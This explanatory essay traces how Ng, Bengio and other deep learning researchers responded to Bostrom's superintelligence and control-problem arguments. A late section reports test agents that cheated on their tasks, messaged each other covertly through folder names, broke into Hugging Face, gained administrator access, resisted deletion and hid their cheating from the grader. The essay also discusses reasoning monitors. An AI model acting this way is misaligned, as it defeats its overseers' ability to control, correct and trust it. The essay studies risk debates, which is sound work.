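# Deep learning pioneers who dismissed the superintelligence books, and those who later changed their minds

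## What the books argued and what deep learning could do when they appeared

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs called neural networks learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun developed much of it and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for this work. Andrew Ng led deep learning groups at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, and taught the subject online to a very large audience. As the technique spread, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) brought an old worry to many general readers, that machines more capable than people might escape human control and perhaps even cause human extinction. All four researchers publicly played down the worry during those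 years, some more firmly than others, though Bengio and Hinton later came to share much of it, unlike LeCun and Ng.

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), only has to be able to do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can do. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Dismissal" means a public statement that loss of control to AI does not deserve worry or work at present. "Reversal" means a later public statement by the same person that the risk is serious and calls for action now.

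### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute. He had written about superintelligent machines since the 1990s, at first mainly for fellow transhumanists, people who hope to remake the human condition through technology. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) found little deep originality in *Superintelligence* and saw its contribution as the rigour Bostrom brought to ideas from the margins of academic life. The book became a best-seller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Its argument has four steps. Critics can dispute any of them, but some could be wrong without undermining the rest.

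Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* starts from the relation between intelligence and goals, which he had worked out two years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he meant only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Since planning skill can serve any final goal, Bostrom concluded that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after axes at right angles on a graph. His examples are deliberately silly, such as a system whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island, calculate the decimals of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

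The thesis is meant to show that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would not necessarily be wise enough to treat it well. One objection is that moral facts may exist and may motivate anyone who fully grasps them. Bostrom replied that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and does not by itself make any particular goal likely. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a reading of the book on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, noted the same limit, observing that Bostrom supposes only that someone *could* program an AI with stable, overriding final goals.

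The danger comes from the second step, which is that certain intermediate goals will usually help with a system's final goal, whatever it is, and a capable planner will tend to find them. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology, and acquiring resources. These are instrumental goals, and the claim that very different systems will share them is the instrumental convergence thesis. Even a modest final goal can produce them. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to keep checking that it had counted correctly, and if nothing else it could do has a higher expected value, it has no reason to stop. The pi machine would cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded more digits. Once it expected more digits from destroying them, Bostrom wrote,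 its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

This step assumes a machine that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal that extends some way into the future. Bostrom himself listed exceptions. A system that faces rivals of similar power, or that has no easy way to expand, may gain little from acquiring resources. Much of the later disagreement is about whether engineers would ever build the kind of machine the thesis describes.

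The third step concerns speed. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent successor. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom gave another reason to expect a fast takeoff, meaning a short transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so the distance between them may be trivial for an engineer. Researchers might work for decades to reach the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee, see nothing alarming, and be one step from a radical superintelligence. The obvious reply in 2014 was that nobody had written code that could substantially improve itself. It was also unclear whether better software design could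 replace slowly acquiring knowledge through experience.

Bostrom concluded from these three steps that the control problem should be solved before anyone builds a superintelligent system. The problem is how to ensure that a system does what its makers want and stays correctable even though it is more capable than they are. People learn from accidents with most technologies, but a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have an instrumental reason to prevent its own correction, and after a fast takeoff there might be no second attempt. Bostrom also suspected that the control problem would take longer to solve than AI itself, so the work had to begin early. *Superintelligence* opens with a fable on this point, in which a flock of sparrows sets out to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper, but puts off the question of how to tame an owl until it has the egg.

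This conclusion is much less convincing if takeoff is slow, because engineers can then find and fix faults in weaker systems first. It does not depend on AI arriving soon. Bostrom seldom made concrete predictions, and he wrote in the book that many of its points were probably wrong.

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Russell's *Human Compatible* kept the core of this argument but framed it differently. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, sorted life into three stages: bacteria, which evolve their bodies and behaviour; humans, who can redesign their behaviour through learning; and a future form of life that could redesign its hardware too. He described outcomes ranging from benign to fatal, and insisted that the danger lay in competence combined with the wrong goals and did not require malice. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, traced the problem to how AI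 researchers define their task, as building machines that optimise a fixed objective. He proposed instead a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it has misjudged what they want. Russell also spent a chapter answering colleagues who denied there was a problem.

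### What the technique could and could not do

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. During training, a program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of rounds, the network can label photographs it was not trained on.

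The core ideas of deep learning date from the mid-1980s or earlier, and for a long time they worked poorly. Most of the field gave up on them while Hinton, Bengio and LeCun carried on. Then computing power and data grew by several orders of magnitude, and in 2012 a team of Hinton's students won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Khatchadourian reported that by 2015 Google's network made errors on 4.8 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, compared with about 5 per cent for people. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio had predicted that describing the content of an image would take at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio answered that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw.

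The other famous results were in games. In 2015 DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before, reported that a single network design had learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score alone. It did about as well as a professional games tester, or better, on more than half of them. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which gives no points until the player has made a long series of correct moves. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many specialists had thought such a win was still a decade away.

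Programs were much weaker at language. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, illustrated this with a puzzle from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. If a large ball crashed right through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, which was made of Styrofoam, the ball or the table? A child can answer this, but programs of the time could not do so reliably. Robots still had trouble with doors. ChatGPT, the first product to put a fluent language model in front of the general public, did not appear until November 2022. A researcher who followed the evidence closely in these years could therefore conclude that progress was faster than almost anyone had forecast, or that the systems still lacked most of what people mean by understanding.

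### Asilomar, Puerto Rico and the open letter

A panel of AI researchers considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion five years before *Superintelligence* appeared. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened it as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel's group on long-term concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention back to shorter-term problems. It also favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex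 systems. But David McAllester, who chaired that group, later told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable with being "ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years".

AAAI lists both Ng and Etzioni as members of the panel, and Ng's name is in the caption to the group photograph from Asilomar. So Ng had encountered the idea among colleagues well before Bostrom made it famous.

Six years later, from 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation co-founded by Tegmark, held a closed meeting in San Juan. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" with Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, as speakers. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for that session, Selman described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers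 since Asilomar. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which was starting to work after more than fifty years. He added that there was still no consensus on what to do about it.

None of the four men attended, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists Ilya Sutskever as a participant. He was a former doctoral student of Hinton's and worked at Google at the time.

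The meeting led to an open letter, which the institute announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January, the date of Galef (2015). *AI Magazine* later printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), listing the earliest signatories in the order they signed. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth, and Etzioni is fifteenth. Ng is not on that list, or among the prominent signatories on the Future of Life Institute's own page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The complete list has more than 11,000 names, so he may have signed without appearing on either short list.

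Three of the best-known deep learning researchers thus signed the same letter as Bostrom and Musk. Their signatures do not show that they shared Bostrom's fears, because the letter mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. It recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and its strongest sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", a goal that applies equally to ordinary systems such as speech recognisers.

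*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the longer document that accompanied the letter, is more explicit but still requires little agreement from its readers. Its short-term part covers jobs, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and software reliability. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which does so by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The long-term part discusses the instrumental goals and the intelligence explosion, citing Bostrom's book and quoting the 2009 panel's scepticism. The case for this work is conditional. If there is a "non-negligible" probability of AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future, the paper argues, some research now is worthwhile, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.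 Someone who put that probability at a few per cent, and thought extinction far less likely, could sign the letter in good conscience.

The letter is therefore poor evidence of alarm, and accounts of its effect should be read with some caution. Conn (2015), writing for the institute that had organised the meeting, said in *The AI Wars* at the end of that year that few AI researchers had worried about safety at its start and that this "all changed quickly". Khatchadourian was more cautious, reporting that a growing number of researchers suspected the deeper questions might be worth addressing, but that most of those with new ethical concerns were busy with privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars.

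### Four claims within a dismissal

A researcher who dismisses the argument may be making any of four claims. The claims are easy to confuse in an interview, and different evidence is relevant to each.

- *It is far off.* Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Others disagreed even then. In a poll of AI researchers that Bostrom conducted, the median answer gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in machine learning, saw a 25 per cent chance by 2030. Surprising progress counts directly against this claim.
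- *It cannot be worked on yet.* Etzioni had looked into the long-term questions decades earlier and found them too remote to think about productively. The claim can fail even if AI is far off, since all it takes is a useful research topic. Russell and colleagues offered several. One was the design of "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or repair. Another was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave, and the document cites a paper on the method from 2000 by Ng and Russell.
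- *It would be easy to control.* Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, accepted that people would have to keep a computer's goals in line with their own, and was "not convinced that this will be difficult". Progress in AI leaves this claim standing. To shake it, a critic has to show that the goals go wrong in ways engineers cannot readily fix.
- *Other harms matter more.* This is a judgement about priorities, and a person can hold it while granting that the risk is real. Bostrom's answer was a calculation of expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. In one of his sketches there is a one per cent chance of a future with vast numbers of digital minds. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present lives. Readers who distrust products of tiny probabilities and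 enormous stakes find this unpersuasive, and Russell and colleagues did not use it.

A researcher whose only argument is that human-level AI is far off should change position when that no longer looks true, but one who believes AI will be easy to control may have no reason to do so in response to the same progress.

### Ford's interviews as a baseline

*Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) is the most useful single source for comparing the four men before any of them changed position. Martin Ford, who writes about technology and employment, interviewed 23 people in AI between February and August 2018, including Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Ng. Nearly all the interviews lasted an hour or more. He asked everyone about AI's effect on jobs, the path to human-level AI, and the risks, including whether superintelligent machines might "someday break free of our control". He also asked each person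 for the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance. Most answered anonymously. Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200, went on record.

Ford's interviewees could revise and expand the edited transcripts before publication, so their answers are closer to considered positions than conference remarks would be. The answers can still be compared only loosely, because the conversations were open-ended and the wording varied. Ford described loss of control as "much more futuristic and speculative" than dangers such as autonomous weapons, which may have influenced some of the people he interviewed. He included Bostrom to give the concern balanced coverage.

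A researcher who dismissed superintelligence, in Ford's book or elsewhere, had not necessarily read *Superintelligence*. Much of the argument took place on blogs and in the popular press, where, as Khatchadourian observed, both sides were caricatured. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* set celebrities against experts in its title, and another piece in the magazine, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), berated journalists for quoting Musk and Hawking under shrill headlines. Researchers who answered reporters' questions in those years were often responding to the headlines rather than to the books. The idea was also much older than the books. Alan Turing had said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Ng had served in 2009 on a panel that discussed Good's intelligence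 explosion. Whether a book reached a given person has to be established case by case. Bengio read *Human Compatible*, while Hinton talked with Bostrom in person and Etzioni polled his colleagues about superintelligence.

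## Andrew Ng and the comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng answered the superintelligence argument by saying that worrying about superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet landed. He used this comparison from 2015 until at least 2018. It combines three of the four claims a dismissal can contain, all except the claim that AI would be easy to control.

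### Three versions, 2015 to 2018

The news site Fusion interviewed Ng in early 2015, some months after Bostrom's book came out, in a piece now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng was then chief scientist at Baidu. The reporter asked about Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI might wipe out the human race. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people on a colonised Mars might be dying of pollution, and someone might ask how he could not care about them, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said an AI that turned evil might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that he did not know which.

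Ng's reason for expecting a long wait was technical. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel texts in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that material. Ng concluded that people learn by a very different method and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The reporter, who had asked whether sentient AI might exist in forty years, noted that his reply did not answer the question.

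Ng gave a shorter version on 9 March 2016 at Structure Data, a technology conference in San Francisco. AlphaGo had won its first game against Lee Sedol the night before. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quoted him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng accepted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to be a threat. He did not object to committees studying the matter but did not want to sit on one, although he had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009.

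In his 2018 interview for *Architects of Intelligence*, Ng spoke of "AGI evil killer robots" and put the colony on Mars a century away rather than several centuries. He added that he was not heartless about children dying of pollution there, but "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". When Ford asked about a fast takeoff, Ng replied that much of the hype about superintelligence came from "very naive and very simplistic extrapolations". He saw no significant risk of superintelligence appearing almost instantly, just as he did not expect Mars to become overpopulated overnight.

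All three versions replace Bostrom's claim with a weaker one. Bostrom's argument requires only a capable planner whose goal differs from what people want. The planner need not be malicious. Nor does it have to be conscious, though Ng told Fusion that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". The press is partly to blame, since the Fusion reporter had asked about celebrities and the end of humanity. But Ford asked a neutral question about a superintelligent system that might break free of human control, and Ng brought up evil robots himself. Even if software will not turn evil, that does not address the concern that a machine could do harm while competently pursuing the goal its makers gave it.

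### The comparison as an argument

Written out in full, Ng's reasoning is roughly this:

1. AI that could escape human control is very far off.
2. Nobody can work productively on a danger so remote.
3. Attention paid to it comes at the expense of harms closer to hand, such as lost jobs and bias.
4. Researchers and political leaders should therefore leave it alone for now.

In 2015, Ng's evidence about translation was a reasonable ground for expecting a long wait. Language models still learn from far more text than a person could read, so he was right that machines and people learn differently. But the models came to translate fluently, and inefficient learning was a poor guide to how well a system could eventually perform. Ng also relied on the authority of those "shipping AI technology" over outsiders like Musk and Hawking. As Splinter pointed out, not all practitioners agreed with him.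 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses a story to show how badly an expert can misjudge the future. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom struck by one neutron releases more neutrons that strike other atoms.

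This is a single anecdote, which Russell chose because its timing is so striking. Experts have also ruled out plenty of things that never happened. After a day, Szilard had only an idea. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942, which left nine years after Szilard's idea to prepare. The story is a good reason to distrust a forecast of "hundreds of years", but a weak reason to expect a fast takeoff.

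Russell's direct reply to Ng addresses the claim that nobody can usefully work on the problem yet. He objects that the Mars comparison makes the risk look easy to manage and suggests that nobody is seriously trying to bring it about, when governments and companies were already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He instead compares the situation to a project to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, eat or drink when they arrived. He adds that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. For example, if astronomers found a large asteroid due to strike the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting forty-nine years before starting work on a solution.

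Russell's version is better than Ng's at representing a sudden danger. Colonists could see overpopulation building slowly and respond as it grew, but a lack of air would kill them on arrival. AI resembles the lack of air only if its dangerous stage comes quickly or without warning, so Ng's rejection of a fast takeoff is very important to his case. Russell's version fits less well in another way, because engineers know exactly what human lungs need, while in 2015 nobody knew what kind of machine a safety researcher should plan for.

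Ng's best answer is that safety work needs real systems to study. History partly supports him. Much of the theoretical work before ChatGPT dealt with idealised agents that maximise an explicit mathematical function, which language models hardly resemble. But other work from that period proved useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT. Ng's own paper with Russell on inverse reinforcement learning came even earlier. The 2017 researchers did need systems to experiment on, but weak ones were enough.

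Ng has kept up the claim about attention longest. In 2018 he called job losses "the biggest ethical problem facing AI", and told Ford that hype about killer robots distracted leaders from a harder conversation about job losses. He favoured a conditional basic income, which would pay unemployed people to study. He also worried that systems pick up bias from text written by people, though he thought bias was easier to reduce in software than in humans.

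Ng offered no evidence that concern about superintelligence had reduced work on any of these problems. The document that accompanied the 2015 open letter covered both these problems and superintelligence. Time and money are limited, so some reduction is plausible, but someone would have to measure it. Even a large reduction would be a mistake only if the long-term risk were small, which Ng assumed in his comparison with Mars.

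### The exchange with Hinton in 2023

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom Ng had taught at Stanford. Ng responded on Twitter, "I don't get it", according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*.

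Ng then talked to people who disagreed with him. In June he posted a video of a conversation with Hinton, in which they agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a rough consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on warming. They also agreed that language models understand the world to some degree. This was a substantial concession from Ng, who was still unworried by the new systems, and it shows that the two men's disagreement was not mainly about how good the models were.

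The tone was sharper by the end of October. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported an interview in which Ng called talk of an existential threat vastly exaggerated. He had also accused large technology companies of promoting the fear to bring in rules that would hurt their competitors. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. Ng denied calling it a conspiracy. He accepted that Hinton was sincere, but said the fears were discouraging students from entering the field and encouraging bad regulation.

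Hinton's departure from Google is a fair counterexample to the idea that all the alarm is commercial, but neither his departure nor the companies' motives show whether the alarm is justified. Ng has interests of his own, since he runs AI Fund, which builds new AI companies, and he expects licensing rules to burden small firms most.

### One chance in ten million

Ng set out his position most fully for a forum on AI risk that the US Senate held on 6 December 2023. Bengio and Russell also gave statements, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Ng wrote that he had spoken to many of the leading people who feared human extinction from AI and still saw no "plausible path" to it. He thought most of their arguments came down to "it could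 happen". He wrote that he could not disprove this, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't attract murderous aliens.

This is unfair to Bostrom, who had described a mechanism in some detail. But Ng later broke the disaster into steps, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the estimates, which few of the other sceptics had tried.

| Step | Ng's estimate | His reason |
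|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Below 1 in 1,000 | Advanced systems already know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm |
| Other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | Below 1 in 100 | Companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying AI risks |
| The system gains the means to kill everyone | Below 1 in 100 | Safeguards surround the tools that could do it, such as nuclear weapons |

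The product is a one in ten million chance over a hundred years. Ng noted that, at a constant rate, AI would be expected to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

In Ng's example of a dangerous goal, people ask a system to cut carbon emissions, and it decides the best way is to get rid of people. The system has no malice, so by 2023 Ng was considering Bostrom's actual claim rather than evil robots.

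If his number is right, his conclusion follows easily. With eight billion people alive, a chance of one in ten million corresponds to 800 expected deaths in a century, far fewer than many ordinary products cause. So the disagreement is about the probabilities he multiplies. Each must be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have already happened. A system able to deceive all the others would be unusually capable and therefore more likely to get hold of a weapon, so one in a hundred may be much too low for the last step. Other leading systems might also share the fault if their makers trained them in similar ways. Someone who put each step at one in ten would get one in a thousand, which is ten thousand times Ng's figure.

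The estimate also covers only one scenario and leaves out existential catastrophes short of extinction. The billion-year figure depends on the risk being the same in every century, but Bostrom was worried about one period of transition. Ng called the calculation hypothetical, admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable, and asked for more rigorous studies, but still held that the true risk was "vanishingly small".

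He wanted the same treatment for other disasters. He wrote that a chatbot can give sensible advice on how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard, and so does the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. As a warning sign, he suggested watching for drug companies becoming able to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply. He also asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out realistic scenarios and their odds. This was a real change from 2016, when he had merely tolerated committees on the subject, though he expected the studies to show that most of the fears were unfounded.

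### Regulating motors and blenders

Ng's views on regulation have hardly changed. He told Ford in 2018 that governments should make rules for particular industries, such as cars or health care, because people can agree on what they want from those, and that regulating AI broadly was less useful. In his Senate statement, he distinguished a technology, such as an electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or an electric car. He argued that a powerful motor can do more damage than a weak one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so it makes sense to regulate medical devices and weapons. He likewise thought it was a mistake to judge an AI model's risk by the computing power used to train it, as a recent White House order had done. He did want more transparency from companies whose products reach very large numbers of people.

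The comparison with motors works well for misuse, where a person decides what the machine is for, but less well for loss of control, because a motor does not plan. Ng's example of the system asked to cut emissions would not fit under any particular application, and it might go wrong before anyone had sold it. Under Ng's definition, a model that a company is still testing in its data centre counts as technology, so the rules he favours would not cover it.

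### Ng in 2026

In March 2026 Ng still thought AGI was decades away, according to Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). His definition is demanding. Two of his tests, given in a summary of another interview by the newsletter The AI Corner, are writing a doctoral thesis after the equivalent of five years' study and learning to drive a truck through unfamiliar rainforest after tens of minutes of practice. He suspects that companies that announce AGI sooner have adopted an easier definition. He may well be right, but a system that fails both tests could still be dangerous, for example if it can break into a company's servers.

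If the newsletter summarises him fairly, Ng has become calmer about jobs. He now expects AI to do 30 to 40 per cent of the work in many occupations and to make the remaining human part more valuable. He had accused talk of superintelligence of distracting people from other problems, mainly job losses. He has since found other examples, including fake intimate images made without the subject's consent, which he said in October deserve strict laws.

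His public statements in autumn 2026 show no reversal. On 17 September he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". He again accused the industry of stoking fear for publicity and to influence regulation, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). Nine days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, in a post that had reached 150 million views. Constantin's outlet examined the wave of posts that followed and found people imitating one another, but no sign of a coordinated campaign. Constantin also noted that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists both loss of control and the risks Ng would put first, which suggests that lawmakers can attend to both.

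In October he discussed the subject at more length on a podcast from *The Economist*. RT en Español's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, says he denied any significant existential risk and called efforts to prevent one unnecessary. When asked about experimental OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Ng treated the break-in as an engineering problem to be solved. He compared AI to commercial aviation, which became safer as investigators learned from faults, and said that each problem developers find makes AI safer. This repeats his earlier point about needing real systems, which now exist.

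The Batch, the newsletter of Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, described the break-in in *Halloween 2026* (2026). In the opening letter, Ng writes that AI has real problems to solve and that people have long used fear-mongering to win publicity or sway investors and politicians. The articles below the letter are unsigned. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on tasks that required them to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. Some agents got stuck and found that they could leave one another messages in folder names on an internal server. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, where they gained administrator-level access and built programs that restarted themselves after deletion.

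The Batch presents the agents' narrow goal, passing a test, as reassuring. But Bostrom argues that even a narrow goal is enough to make a system seek access and resist removal. The agents also recognised that the intrusion was unethical and went ahead anyway. That undermines the reason Ng had given the Senate for his lowest estimate, which was that advanced systems know people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. None of this makes extinction likely, and the agents were far from pursuing it. They were also running on unreleased models in a company's tests, a stage that Ng's proposed rules would not regulate.

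Other details of the case favour Ng. OpenAI traced the behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating, tasks the agents could not finish, and agents picking up goals from each other. Nobody could have listed these causes in 2015. Russell and his colleagues had anticipated the general kind of fault in their example of the robot vacuum cleaner, but engineers need to know the particular causes to fix anything. OpenAI said that monitors that follow a model's reasoning would have flagged the break-in more than a day ahead if it had been using them on those tests. The newsletter therefore recommends better engineering over a pause in development.

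The comparison with aviation depends on investigators being able to find the faults. An aircraft does not hide a cracked wing, but the agents, most of which already had the right answers, kept returning to Hugging Face to learn how the test was graded so that they could hide their cheating. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the 17,600 actions they took in its systems. Ng's approach will keep working as long as investigators can do the same with more capable systems, and his critics doubt that they always will.

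## Yoshua Bengio: from "science fiction" in 2018 to public warning in 2023

In 2018 Yoshua Bengio gave Ford almost the same answer as Ng. Superintelligence did not concern him, and he thought talk of it distracted from more pressing problems. Five years later he and Hinton were the lead signatories of the statement on extinction that Ng said he did not understand. Bengio has since described the change in enough detail to show which earlier beliefs he abandoned, and roughly when.

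### What he said in 2016 and 2018

In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, a January 2016 interview for *MIT Technology Review*, Bengio told Knight (2016) that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI. Knight asked about the idea that AI could start improving itself and then become difficult to control. Bengio replied that a machine learning system does improve itself, but "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways", by working through millions of examples. He said the algorithms in his lab were "not at all like little virus things that are self-programming".

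This accurately described the systems of 2016. A network that labels photographs gets better only at that task. But Good and Bostrom had been writing about a machine that could do the work of an AI researcher. Bengio's answer shows that nobody had built such a machine yet, but it doesn't address what would happen once somebody did.

Bengio named two large gaps. One was unsupervised learning, or learning from data that nobody has labelled. To train a driverless car, people had to mark by hand which parts of a picture were pedestrians and which were road, and neither children nor animals learn that way. The other gap was language. He would credit a machine with understanding once it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it as reasonably as a person would. "We are still far from that," he said. Few sceptics at the time offered a test that anyone could check later. Language models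 have since narrowed both gaps, because they learn mostly from unlabelled text by predicting the next word.

When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." He added that misuse worried him more than computers taking over the world, and mentioned military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

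His answer in *Architects of Intelligence* was a little firmer. Ford asked about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, and about an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Bengio said he was "not concerned about these things", though he thought it was fine for some people to study them. He said such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now". He had no idea whether that might change in a few decades, but for him it was science fiction. He wanted governments to act on autonomous weapons, biased data and political advertising, and he had signed a letter pressing KAIST, a Korean university, to stay out of research on weapons with no human in the loop.

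Unlike Ng, Bengio did not make the idea sound silly, and he admitted that he could not see more than a few decades ahead. He also told Ford how badly he had misjudged his own field. In 2014 his group had a program that wrote captions for pictures, which a year earlier he would have said was not possible so soon. He took surprises like this as good news about deep learning. At least in the interview, he did not consider that he might be misjudging how far off dangerous systems were in the same way.

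### From *Human Compatible* to GPT-4

*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay Bengio published in August 2023, is his fullest account of how his views changed. He recalls that before 2023 he thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". The systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened, and he expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before any danger arrived. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it. So, like Ng, he thought nobody could usefully work on the problem yet.

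In 2019 he read and evaluated a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which made him more aware of a possible existential risk. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not yet absorbed emotionally what it implied for him and his career. He still believed that AI research was on a good course overall and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought existential risk deserved some attention but would matter only in the distant future. That autumn he debated these questions online with Russell and LeCun, and he continued his research as before.

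In his research, he tried to give neural networks what he calls system 2 abilities, the slow, deliberate reasoning people use for a hard sum rather than the quick intuition they use to recognise a face. He traces this work to his group's research on attention almost a decade earlier. Attention lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for the next step. It led to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

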